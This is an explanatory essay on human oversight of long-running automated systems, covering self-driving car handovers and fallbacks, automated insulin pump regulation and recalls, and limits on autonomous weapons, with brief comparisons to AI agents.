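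Those drivers apparently expected the car to respond. People may feel safer on a test track than on a public road, so the crash rate may not apply to ordinary traffic. The result still shows that passive monitoring can weaken readiness, so that after half an hour without having to act, even a driver who is looking at the road does not recognise the need to intervene. Regulation 157 relies less on vigilance because the driver is allowed to look away, the system gives a clear signal, and the car stops if the driver does not respond.

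These experiments support a fallback state more strongly than they support a ten-second wait. Some drivers will be too slow with any realistic wait, but most of those cases are only an inconvenience if the car can stop by itself. Doubling the wait would give more drivers time to take over, but a car at 130 km/h would travel another 361 metres during the extra ten seconds.

### The user-in-charge in British law

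The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for the driving during and after such a handover. Before a vehicle may drive itself under the Act, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. This company, called the *authorised self-driving entity*, will usually be the manufacturer or software developer. The government must also publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

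For some journeys the Act requires a *user-in-charge*, a person who sits where they can take control but isn't driving. While the automated feature is engaged, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for matters like insurance. If the vehicle issues a transition demand, the immunity lasts until the end of the transition period. After that, the user is legally responsible as a driver, even if they have not touched the wheel.

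The Act does not fix that period in seconds. The authorisation must give the user enough time to prepare and take control, and the vehicle must deal safely with a user who fails to do so. Take-over times vary, so if the authority chose a period close to the median, many users would become responsible under criminal law for a moving car before they were ready to drive it.

Other vehicles, such as taxis with only passengers aboard, will make journeys with *no user-in-charge*. A licensed operator must then oversee the journey and respond to problems such as a breakdown, while the authorised company remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. One company can hold both roles. Some scholars have proposed similar scales of responsibility for software agents.

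Most of this is not yet in operation, and no serious crash has tested the new division of responsibility. In June 2025 the Department for Transport brought forward its target for small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026. The pilots come under a separate permit scheme, and the department planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. It opened a call for evidence on the detailed rules in December 2025. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, still refers to listing under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under that Act, the insurer compensates people injured by a listed vehicle that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

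### The global regulation adopted in 2026

Regulation 157 assumes that a driver is in the car. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted wider rules for automated driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The forum adopted two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which falls under a separate treaty that includes the United States, Canada and China. This version applies through each country's own law.

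Neither version of the rules makes driverless cars legal everywhere at once. The UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to take effect in January 2027. A country can object to the new approval regulation or decline to apply it from the starting date, under the procedure in a United Nations notice (2026).

The new rules also rely less on fixed numbers. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules give more weight to the manufacturer's safety management, its *safety case* (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring in service than to strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case can cover city junctions and empty taxis, where giving a driver ten seconds to take over makes no sense. But judging a safety case takes expertise and access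 to the manufacturer's data, whereas an inspector can find a breach of the ten-second rule by seeing on a recorder that the vehicle waited only eight seconds.

### Cruise, 2 October 2023: a fallback that injured

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next seconds from the investigation Cruise commissioned. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles an hour (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again with her underneath.

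This second movement was the taxi's fallback manoeuvre. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision, so that they would not block the road or be hit again. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and therefore made the car pull over instead of staying still. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

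NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has confirmed that the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres). It stopped there because one wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear the collision on a slightly delayed feed, but the car was already moving.

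Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until it has accounted for every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it. The timings support him. The second movement lasted seven seconds, so a ten-second hold would have kept the car still until staff were connected, and a rule requiring their approval before it moved would probably have prevented the dragging. He also notes that the industry's term "minimal risk condition" only means a stable stop and does not guarantee minimal risk.

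Always staying put can also be dangerous, because a car may have stopped on a level crossing or in front of a fire engine. The city had already complained about stranded robotaxis blocking emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that the complaints may have encouraged designs that clear the road too readily. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would have stayed stationary in this collision. The company estimated that, without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, ordinary road testing could easily miss the fault.

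Regulation 157 did not apply to a driverless taxi on a US city street, and its ban on moving off might not have solved the problem even if it had. The ban applies after a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but the system is allowed to continue after an emergency stop. The system must also respond, for example by stopping, to a collision that a careful driver would recognise. Cruise's software detected a collision but misclassified it, so a rule that depends on the car's own classification could fail in the same way.

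The new UN rules may have a related gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the April draft from a standards body for vehicle engineers, noted that manufacturers would not have to report a failed fallback if the car stopped in an unsafe place or if conflicts occurred on the way. The drafters amended the fallback requirements before the June vote. A separate amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in part of the global text. The newer term fits the Cruise case better because it implies reduced risk rather than minimal risk.

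A recorder is of limited use if the operator alone decides which part of the recording the regulator sees. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA discovered the omission when it watched a video it had requested. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and in 2024 the company agreed with NHTSA to pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision.

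### San Francisco, 20 December 2025: too many requests at once

Waiting for remote staff works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that Waymo's driverless taxis stood in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

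Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that remote confirmation was part of the problem. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The company suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves.

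Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests, staff or stranded cars, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly such a system can fail. The average number of busy staff is the rate of requests multiplied by the time each one takes, as it is for people who review an AI agent's actions.

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request for help an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds of staff time, about eight people will be busy at any moment, so a team of 12 seems large enough. But if a power cut makes each moving car send a request every ten minutes, the fleet will initially send 100 requests a minute and the team can answer only 24. Waiting cars send no further requests, so the queue eventually levels off, but only when about 760 cars are standing still, each waiting about half an hour for help.

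Doubling the team to 24 would still leave about 520 cars waiting, for around 11 minutes each. The original team of 12 could cope if each car asked for help only once every 50 minutes. Waymo chose to reduce the requests, and is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should keep traffic moving, but it also removes human checks, and Waymo does not say how often its staff had told a car not to go.

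The hypothetical team of 12 would have met a staffing ratio based on an ordinary week. Such a ratio works only if requests are independent, but a power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help at once. A regulator could instead ask an operator to show how its fleet performs in a simulated city-wide failure. It could also require the operator to start withdrawing cars once the average wait for help passes a set number of seconds. Waymo did pause its service, but it did so voluntarily and after the backlog had formed.

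Staffing rules also work only if the cars can reach the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the same power cut knocked out mobile phone networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the street. A larger team can't help a car that has no connection, so the car needs a way to get clear of traffic on its own.

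## Automated insulin delivery: continuous operation within narrow bounds

A car can stop at the roadside if its driver doesn't respond, but an insulin pump can't safely stop for long, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin will end up in hospital. US law nevertheless allows automated pumps to run day and night for years without anyone approving individual doses.

### A decision every five minutes

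People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin makes glucose rise and can let acid build up dangerously in the blood, while too much makes glucose fall too far (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, seizures or death. An insulin pump supplies a slow background flow (*basal* insulin) and larger single doses (*boluses*) for meals or to correct a high reading.

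In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. An algorithm combines the reading with the recent trend and the insulin already given, then adjusts the pump to raise, lower or suspend the flow. The next reading shows how glucose is responding, and the cycle starts again. Medtronic's SmartGuard algorithm adjusts the dose every five minutes, aiming for a target of 100, 110 or 120 milligrams of glucose per decilitre (mg/dL), according to clearance documents published by the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2025).

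An automated insulin delivery system that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day and more than 105,000 a year. A person who spent 30 seconds reviewing each one would need almost two and a half hours a day and would have to wake 96 times in an eight-hour night. Users still enter the carbohydrates in their meals, respond to alarms and replace the sensor every week or two, and they can switch the automation off. The time between interventions is therefore a few hours by day and the whole night while the user sleeps.

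### The special controls in US law

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the rules for these algorithms in section 862.1356 of title 21 of the federal regulations. The agency created the category in December 2019 for Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ algorithm. A manufacturer must meet "special controls" and show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

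The controls closely define what the algorithm may do. It may normally take readings only from sensors, and command only pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this kind of use. The connection must be secure, and the label must name the compatible drugs. The manufacturer must provide clinical data that represent the intended users and a study showing that those users can operate the device safely.

Tests must also show that treatment stays safe when a connection fails and when it returns. The device must record every command and the pump's confirmation of it, malfunctions, alarms, the user's acknowledgements and lost connections. Different companies may make the sensor, the algorithm and the pump, so the manufacturer needs a plan for who handles complaints, reports injuries and investigates faults.

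The regulation mostly requires what is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". It sets no maximum dose, running time or response time, and the numbers appear instead in the clearance of each device. How well the regulation protects patients therefore depends heavily on the quality of the FDA's review. A single legal cap on doses would be hard to write, because Control-IQ serves people who use from 5 to 200 units of insulin a day.

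### Dose limits and the return to a fixed programme

The table shows how several products limit or interrupt delivery.

| Product | Trigger | Automatic response | How normal delivery resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | An automatic correction bolus | No second one within 60 minutes | Automatically |
| Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose | Glucose is low or soon will be | Suspends insulin for 30 minutes to 2 hours | Automatically, or sooner if the user chooses |
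| Omnipod 5 | No sensor data for 20 minutes | Gives no more than the programmed basal rate | Automatically, after a valid reading |
| Tandem Mobi pump | The pump detects a blockage | Suspends all insulin | The user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery |

The hourly limit on corrections and the two-hour limit on suspension are pre-set. The Omnipod 5 also has a fallback state for when sensor data is missing, according to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy. At a programmed rate of one unit an hour, the pump would give at most eight units during an eight-hour night without sensor data. Users and their doctors choose that rate in advance, so the fallback relies on a treatment they already know.

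The Omnipod 5 also leaves its fallback state by itself, whereas a stopped car or a throttled trading system has to wait for a person to restart it. Waiting makes sense only if someone will be available and the delay does little harm. A sleeping pump user may not be available for hours, so it makes sense for the system to resume automatically if it can verify that the missing data have returned.

Another pump, the iLet, lets users enter glucose measurements by hand when the sensor is unavailable. This keeps the automation running, but only while someone is awake to take measurements. The FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces advises using manual entry for the shortest possible time.

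Insulin already under the skin keeps acting for hours after a pump suspends delivery, so suspension doesn't work like a stop function on a computer. In a test of Medtronic's suspension feature, researchers raised the insulin flow of 71 volunteers to push their glucose down. They succeeded with 69, of whom 27 still had a hypoglycaemic event. The test was deliberately harsh, but it shows why the algorithm has to act on a prediction. In the loss formula, the time to halt would have to include the time the last dose takes to wear off.

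### Evidence from trials and ordinary use

Sue Brown and colleagues published the main early trial of Control-IQ in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. For six months, they compared it with a pump and sensor without automatic control in 168 people aged 14 or over. The main measure was *time in range*, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. According to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems*, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Both groups had sensors, so better information alone doesn't explain the gain.

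Later trials had similar results. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, pooled seven randomised trials and found an average gain of 11.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97). The gain was similar by day and by night, which supports the case for unsupervised operation because users sleep through most of the night. The trials did not show a clear reduction in time below 70 mg/dL during the day.

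Automated delivery also seems to help people with type 2 diabetes, who still make some insulin but respond to it poorly. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 adults and found a gain of about 22 points. Clearance for one group of patients does not automatically cover another, and the FDA extended its clearance of the Omnipod 5 algorithm to type 2 diabetes in August 2024 (American College of Physicians, 2024).

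None of these trials followed people for years. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* examined more than 9,000 users over 12 months. The automation was active for a median of 94% of the time, and the gain of over ten points lasted all year. The data came from Tandem's own database and covered only people who had used the system for 12 consecutive months, so the study left out anyone who stopped sooner.

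Rare faults are harder to find. Even counting both groups, the 2019 trial covered only about 84 person-years, so a fault that occurs once in a thousand person-years would probably not have appeared. The regulation allows the FDA to require further data collection after a product goes on sale.

Evidence for later products can also be less rigorous. Medtronic supported SmartGuard with a study that 212 people completed, but it had no comparison group. Most participants had used automated delivery before, and some kept it on during the baseline period. Medtronic then used simulated patients to argue that the results would hold with a different sensor.

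### Updating the software within an approved plan

A system that runs for years needs software updates, and a manufacturer normally has to notify the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Since an amendment to the U.S. Code in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a *predetermined change control plan* with the product, and the manufacturer may then make the changes it describes without a new application.

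The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the agency wants a limited number of specific modifications, so a general promise to improve the product would not be enough.

A plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain the part of an algorithm that predicts glucose, provided that each new version keeps simulated patients in range for at least as long as the old one did and below 70 mg/dL for no more than 4% of the time. A version that failed either test would not be installed on pumps, and switching to a different drug would require a new application.

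The statute also prevents two ways of weakening the original review. The product must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get an inadequate version cleared by promising to fix it. Later applicants may compare their products only with the version the FDA cleared before any planned changes. Otherwise, each product could differ slightly from the last until the newest had little in common with anything the agency had reviewed. The EU AI Act addresses a similar problem with its concept of "substantial modification".

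SmartGuard's plan is narrower than the hypothetical one because it lets Medtronic add compatible pumps and sensors but not rewrite the dosing algorithm. The algorithm continually adapts to each user's insulin needs, but the FDA reviewed that ability before sale. Regulators therefore need to know, for a device that changes while in use, which changes the original tests covered and which create a new version.

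Tests can still miss a dangerous combination of events. The special controls already required tests of what happens when a connection returns, but in February 2025 Tandem began to recall pumps running version 7.9 of its software. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), the software miscalculated glucose trends after a gap in sensor data if the reading before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin.

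The FDA record covers 85 Mobi pumps and attributes the defect to a software design change. As an emergency remedy, Tandem told users to turn the algorithm off and rely on the pump's fallback, its programmed settings. In August 2025 the company began another recall because the software could trigger an unexpected correction bolus with one type of sensor, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025).

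### When the algorithm works and the sensor is wrong

In November 2025 Abbott told customers to discard certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they gave falsely low glucose readings. By 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The notice doesn't separate users of automated pumps from people who chose their own doses, so readers can't tell from it how well the automated systems performed.

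Simple arithmetic shows how they could fail. If an algorithm holds the sensor reading at its target:

true glucose = target − sensor error

An algorithm cannot correct a constant sensor error that it has no way to detect. If the target were 110 mg/dL and the sensor read 60 mg/dL too low, true glucose would settle around 170, still within range. If the sensor read 60 too high, true glucose would settle around 50, which is dangerously low. Meals and dose limits would change the exact figures.

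Sensors have also failed in the more dangerous direction. In September 2024 the FDA announced a recall of Libre 3 sensors that could read too high, and ACP reported two injuries. Injury totals also depend on how many people wore faulty sensors and how large the errors were, so the smaller number doesn't mean that high readings are safer.

The fallback for missing data does not help here because readings keep arriving on time. A falsely low reading can make the system suspend delivery when the user needs more insulin. Each suspension can last at most two hours, but the system can suspend delivery again, and the log would show a correct response to every reading.

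Only a separate measurement can reveal the sensor's error. Abbott advised users to check with a blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings didn't match their symptoms, which requires someone to be awake and to suspect the readings. A regulator could require regular meter checks, but sensors are popular largely because they replace such checks.

Faults can also occur between the pump and the body. In 2026 Insulet found that some Omnipod devices could leak insulin through a small tear in the tube. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reported that the correction covered around 7 million devices and that Insulet had 24 reports of serious adverse events. With such a leak, the pump can record a dose as delivered when the user has received only part of it. The loop offers some protection because the algorithm can increase insulin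 delivery when the sensor detects rising glucose.

A false alarm in the pump itself can be worse because it stops the loop. According to an FDA announcement reported by Newsroom America (2026) in November, certain Tandem Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin delivery until the user responded. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault.

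This safeguard fails if nobody responds to the alarm, and a sleeping user may miss it. Restarting automatically would also be risky, because a real blockage could clear and release a build-up of insulin at once. A safer design might retest the line after a short wait and alert a second person if the user doesn't respond.

### Conditions that most AI agents don't meet

An insulin pump delivers one drug to one person, so engineers can list nearly everything it might do wrong. Users choose the treatment with a doctor and receive training before the automation starts. Nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose agent, and it may harm people who never agreed to its use.

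Glucose readings also provide a frequent measure of how well the pump is working. A software agent that monitors whether a website responds has a similar measure, but there is no comparable reading for whether an email was wise or a contract fair. An agent's own report that it has finished a task is a poor substitute. Even a good measure can fail, as the sensor recalls show, so a system that runs for long periods also needs an occasional check from an independent source.

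Trials of insulin pumps are informative because the pumps do the same basic task for every user, with the same target range. Two users of a general-purpose agent may give it completely different work, so a good average result is weak evidence of how it will do on the next assignment. Unlike a pump responding to glucose levels, the agent may also read messages from people trying to manipulate it.

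Unlike insulin algorithms, most agents can stop without endangering anyone. A cap of 100 consecutive unreviewed actions would be reasonable for some agents, but it would interrupt an insulin algorithm after 8 hours and 20 minutes, possibly while its user was asleep.

An owner could give an agent a job narrow enough to justify similar freedom. For example, an agent that could only restart a failed web server, at most three times an hour, might safely run for months if a separate monitor checked the site. If the agent also had access to a payment card, it would need new limits and new tests.

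## Autonomous weapons: limits on time, area and targets

Unlike an insulin pump, an autonomous weapon acts on people who have not consented to its use, and it can strike hours after a commander last assessed the area. The main proposals for regulating these weapons therefore limit how long and where they operate and what they may attack.

### Judgement before the facts are known

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It doesn't have to use AI and may only compare sensor readings with a stored description, such as the signal of an air-defence radar. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

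International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Its rule of *proportionality* prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If nobody monitors an autonomous weapon after activation, nobody can notice that either condition has been met.

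Suppose that at 6:00 a commander launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The weapon will search 25 square kilometres for up to six hours and attack the first military lorry it detects. Surveillance shows a supply depot with no civilians nearby, so the attack is lawful on those facts. At 8:00 several hundred people fleeing fighting elsewhere stop beside the depot. At 8:20 the weapon detects a lorry next to them and dives into it.

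The weapon has identified its target correctly, because the lorry is still a military objective. The proportionality judgement is wrong because the commander assumed that no civilians would be present. However, the law assesses commanders on the information reasonably available when they decide, so this commander may not have broken any rule unless the refugees' presence was foreseeable. A one-hour limit would have ended the search at 7:00. Live video and a working radio link would have given an operator 20 minutes to cancel the attack.

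A simple model shows how quickly such a judgement can go out of date. If the risk that civilians enter the area is the same every hour:

chance that the area is still clear = (1 − hourly risk)^hours

If the risk that someone enters the area is 10% an hour, the chance that no one has entered is 95% after half an hour, 81% after two hours and 53% after six. If arrivals are equally likely everywhere, a quarter of the area has about a quarter of the risk, so six hours there are as safe as an hour and a half in the whole area. An operator can therefore get around a law that limits only time by using a larger area, or one that limits only area by running the weapon for longer. This calculation understates the risk when people move together, because one evacuation order can fill every road.

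Delay alone doesn't create the problem. A cruise missile can fly for over an hour, but planners usually choose its target before launch and can study who is likely to be there.

### The ICRC's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, proposed new binding rules in May 2021. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to apply force against people (Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, 2022). It objects to the second group on ethical grounds, because sensors and software would replace human decisions about life and death. A time limit would not remove this objection, so the ban would apply even to a weapon that operated for one minute.

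For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends a combination of limits:

- on types of target, for instance only objects that are military by nature;
- on duration, geographical scope and scale of use;
- on situations of use, for instance only where no civilians are present.

It also wants people to supervise the weapon effectively and to be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. More recently, the ICRC (2026) added that the weapon should self-destruct or self-neutralise where necessary.

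The limit on targets excludes cases that a sensor handles badly. A tank is military by nature, but a civilian lorry becomes a military objective only through its use, for example if it carries ammunition. The limit does not protect people standing beside a tank. A rule that allows attacks only where there are no civilians would protect them, but it also needs a time limit, because civilians could arrive after 6:00, when the commander in the example checked and found none.

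A limit on scale restricts how many attacks can follow from one decision. If a commander launches 50 loitering munitions at once, a single judgement covers up to 50 strikes, so the number of unreviewed strikes grows even if the duration and area stay the same.

The ICRC says limits on autonomous weapons should allow human judgement and control over a specific attack, but it does not specify a number of hours or square kilometres. In effect, the test is whether the commander can still foresee the circumstances of the strike. A weapon might pass that test for a day in a patch of open sea, but for only a few minutes in a town.

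### Mines that must expire

Treaties have set exact time limits for simpler weapons. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 prohibits laying unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. The drafters specified a fallback state and a deadline because a mine has no intentions to assess and cannot contact an operator.

States now discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose Amended Protocol II (1996) limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft can remain active. At least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must deactivate most of the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 of all those scattered still works as a mine after 120 days.

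These numbers show that states can agree on a maximum duration and even on how often the fallback may fail. They are easier to test than a commander's judgement, because an engineer can activate a sample of mines and count those that still work. But 30 days was a compromise for weapons that had stayed active for decades, and it would be far too long for a weapon searching a populated area.

### US Directive 3000.09

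*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It binds the Department of Defense but is not a statute, so the department can change it without Congress. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and a commander can exercise this judgment when deciding to activate a weapon.

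The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each strike, and its definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that need no such approval. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

Testing must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within the time and area the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. If an enemy jams the radio link, the weapon can't get that input and must end the engagement.

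The 2012 version of the directive limited time but not area. Scharre (2023), who worked on that version at the Pentagon, notes that the revision added the geographical limit. The revision also changed the testing standard from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement.

Commanders choose these limits, much as US brokers choose their own trading thresholds. The hypothetical commander intended a search of six hours over 25 square kilometres, and the weapon struck within both limits, so it could hit the crowd at the depot and still satisfy this part of the directive. The limits keep a weapon within the commander's plan but don't restrict how long or large a search the commander can plan.

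| Rule or proposal | Time | Area and targets | At the limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | One hour after loss of control | Unanchored contact mines at sea | Mine becomes harmless | Treaty |
| Amended Protocol II, 1996 | 30 days, with a backup by 120 | Remotely delivered anti-personnel mines | Mine destroys or deactivates itself | Treaty |
| ICRC position, 2021 | Limited, without a number | Limited area; no attacks on people | People can deactivate the weapon | Proposal |
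| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | As the commander and operator intend | Area as they intend; no general ban on human targets | Weapon ends the engagement or obtains operator input | US policy |

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A version with substantially different algorithms, missions, environments or targets needs a new review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) urged the Pentagon to make these reviews transparent and to limit waivers, which the directive allows in cases of urgent military need.

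On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. News outlets do not appear to have reported a new version by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, June 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If Congress enacted the provision, the Pentagon could no longer remove it by revising its own policy.

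US military targeting doctrine has moved towards less frequent human approval. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says an April 2026 revision envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person would then supervise the system ("on the loop") instead of approving each action ("in the loop"). The doctrine also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas, and the Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

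### Patriot in 2003: approval without independent information

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that can fire automatically or recommend a shot to its crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

On the night of 22 March, a unit in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base. The unit's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Tornado had not answered an electronic request to identify itself. The unit's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. In findings that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, its board of inquiry said that the crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing.

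The Patriot crew formally controlled the decision, but most of what they knew came from the system they were supposed to check. The unit's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had no direct link to battalion headquarters. Because they had so little independent information, their approval hardly counts as a human intervention.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew were preparing for a possible shot, but the system was in automatic mode, so an order to bring launchers from standby to ready caused it to fire. A control panel should therefore make clear which command is the last before a strike.

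A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This design suited a heavy missile attack, but the Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 units deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, two fatal errors would mean a rate of one in a million, which ordinary testing would almost certainly miss.

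The board recommended more operator involvement and control. Another approval button would add little if the operator sees the same mistaken label and has only seconds to object. In the driving experiments, some people who were watching the road still failed to act. A second source of information, such as headquarters' picture of friendly flights, would give the operator a reason to refuse. Commanders could also reserve automatic fire for periods when many missiles are likely. Either precaution could delay a necessary shot and let a missile kill the people the Patriot protects.

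Directive 3000.09 exempts some operator-supervised defences from senior review if they intercept sudden or massed attacks and select only materiel targets. The exemption covers the defence of bases and of vehicles with people aboard, so a missile-defence system like Patriot could qualify. Human supervision is one of the conditions for the exemption, even though the supervisors of such a system may have the least time to intervene.

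### The negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In a 2023 report, the Convention's group of governmental experts said that states should, when necessary, limit the weapons' targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of their operation. The group's working draft of May 2025 kept such limits and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but set no maximum time or area. According to A News, the group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the Convention's Review Conference in November 2026, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

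The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), governments instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol is possible but not guaranteed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity.

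Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument". The resolution may have attracted more support than a treaty because "instrument" could include a non-binding text.

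States that consider existing law sufficient argue that it already covers every weapon and makes commanders responsible. They can add that autonomy might reduce civilian deaths. The US memorandum of June 2026 claims that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, and accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. If those competitors ignored a treaty, states that obeyed it could be at a military disadvantage.

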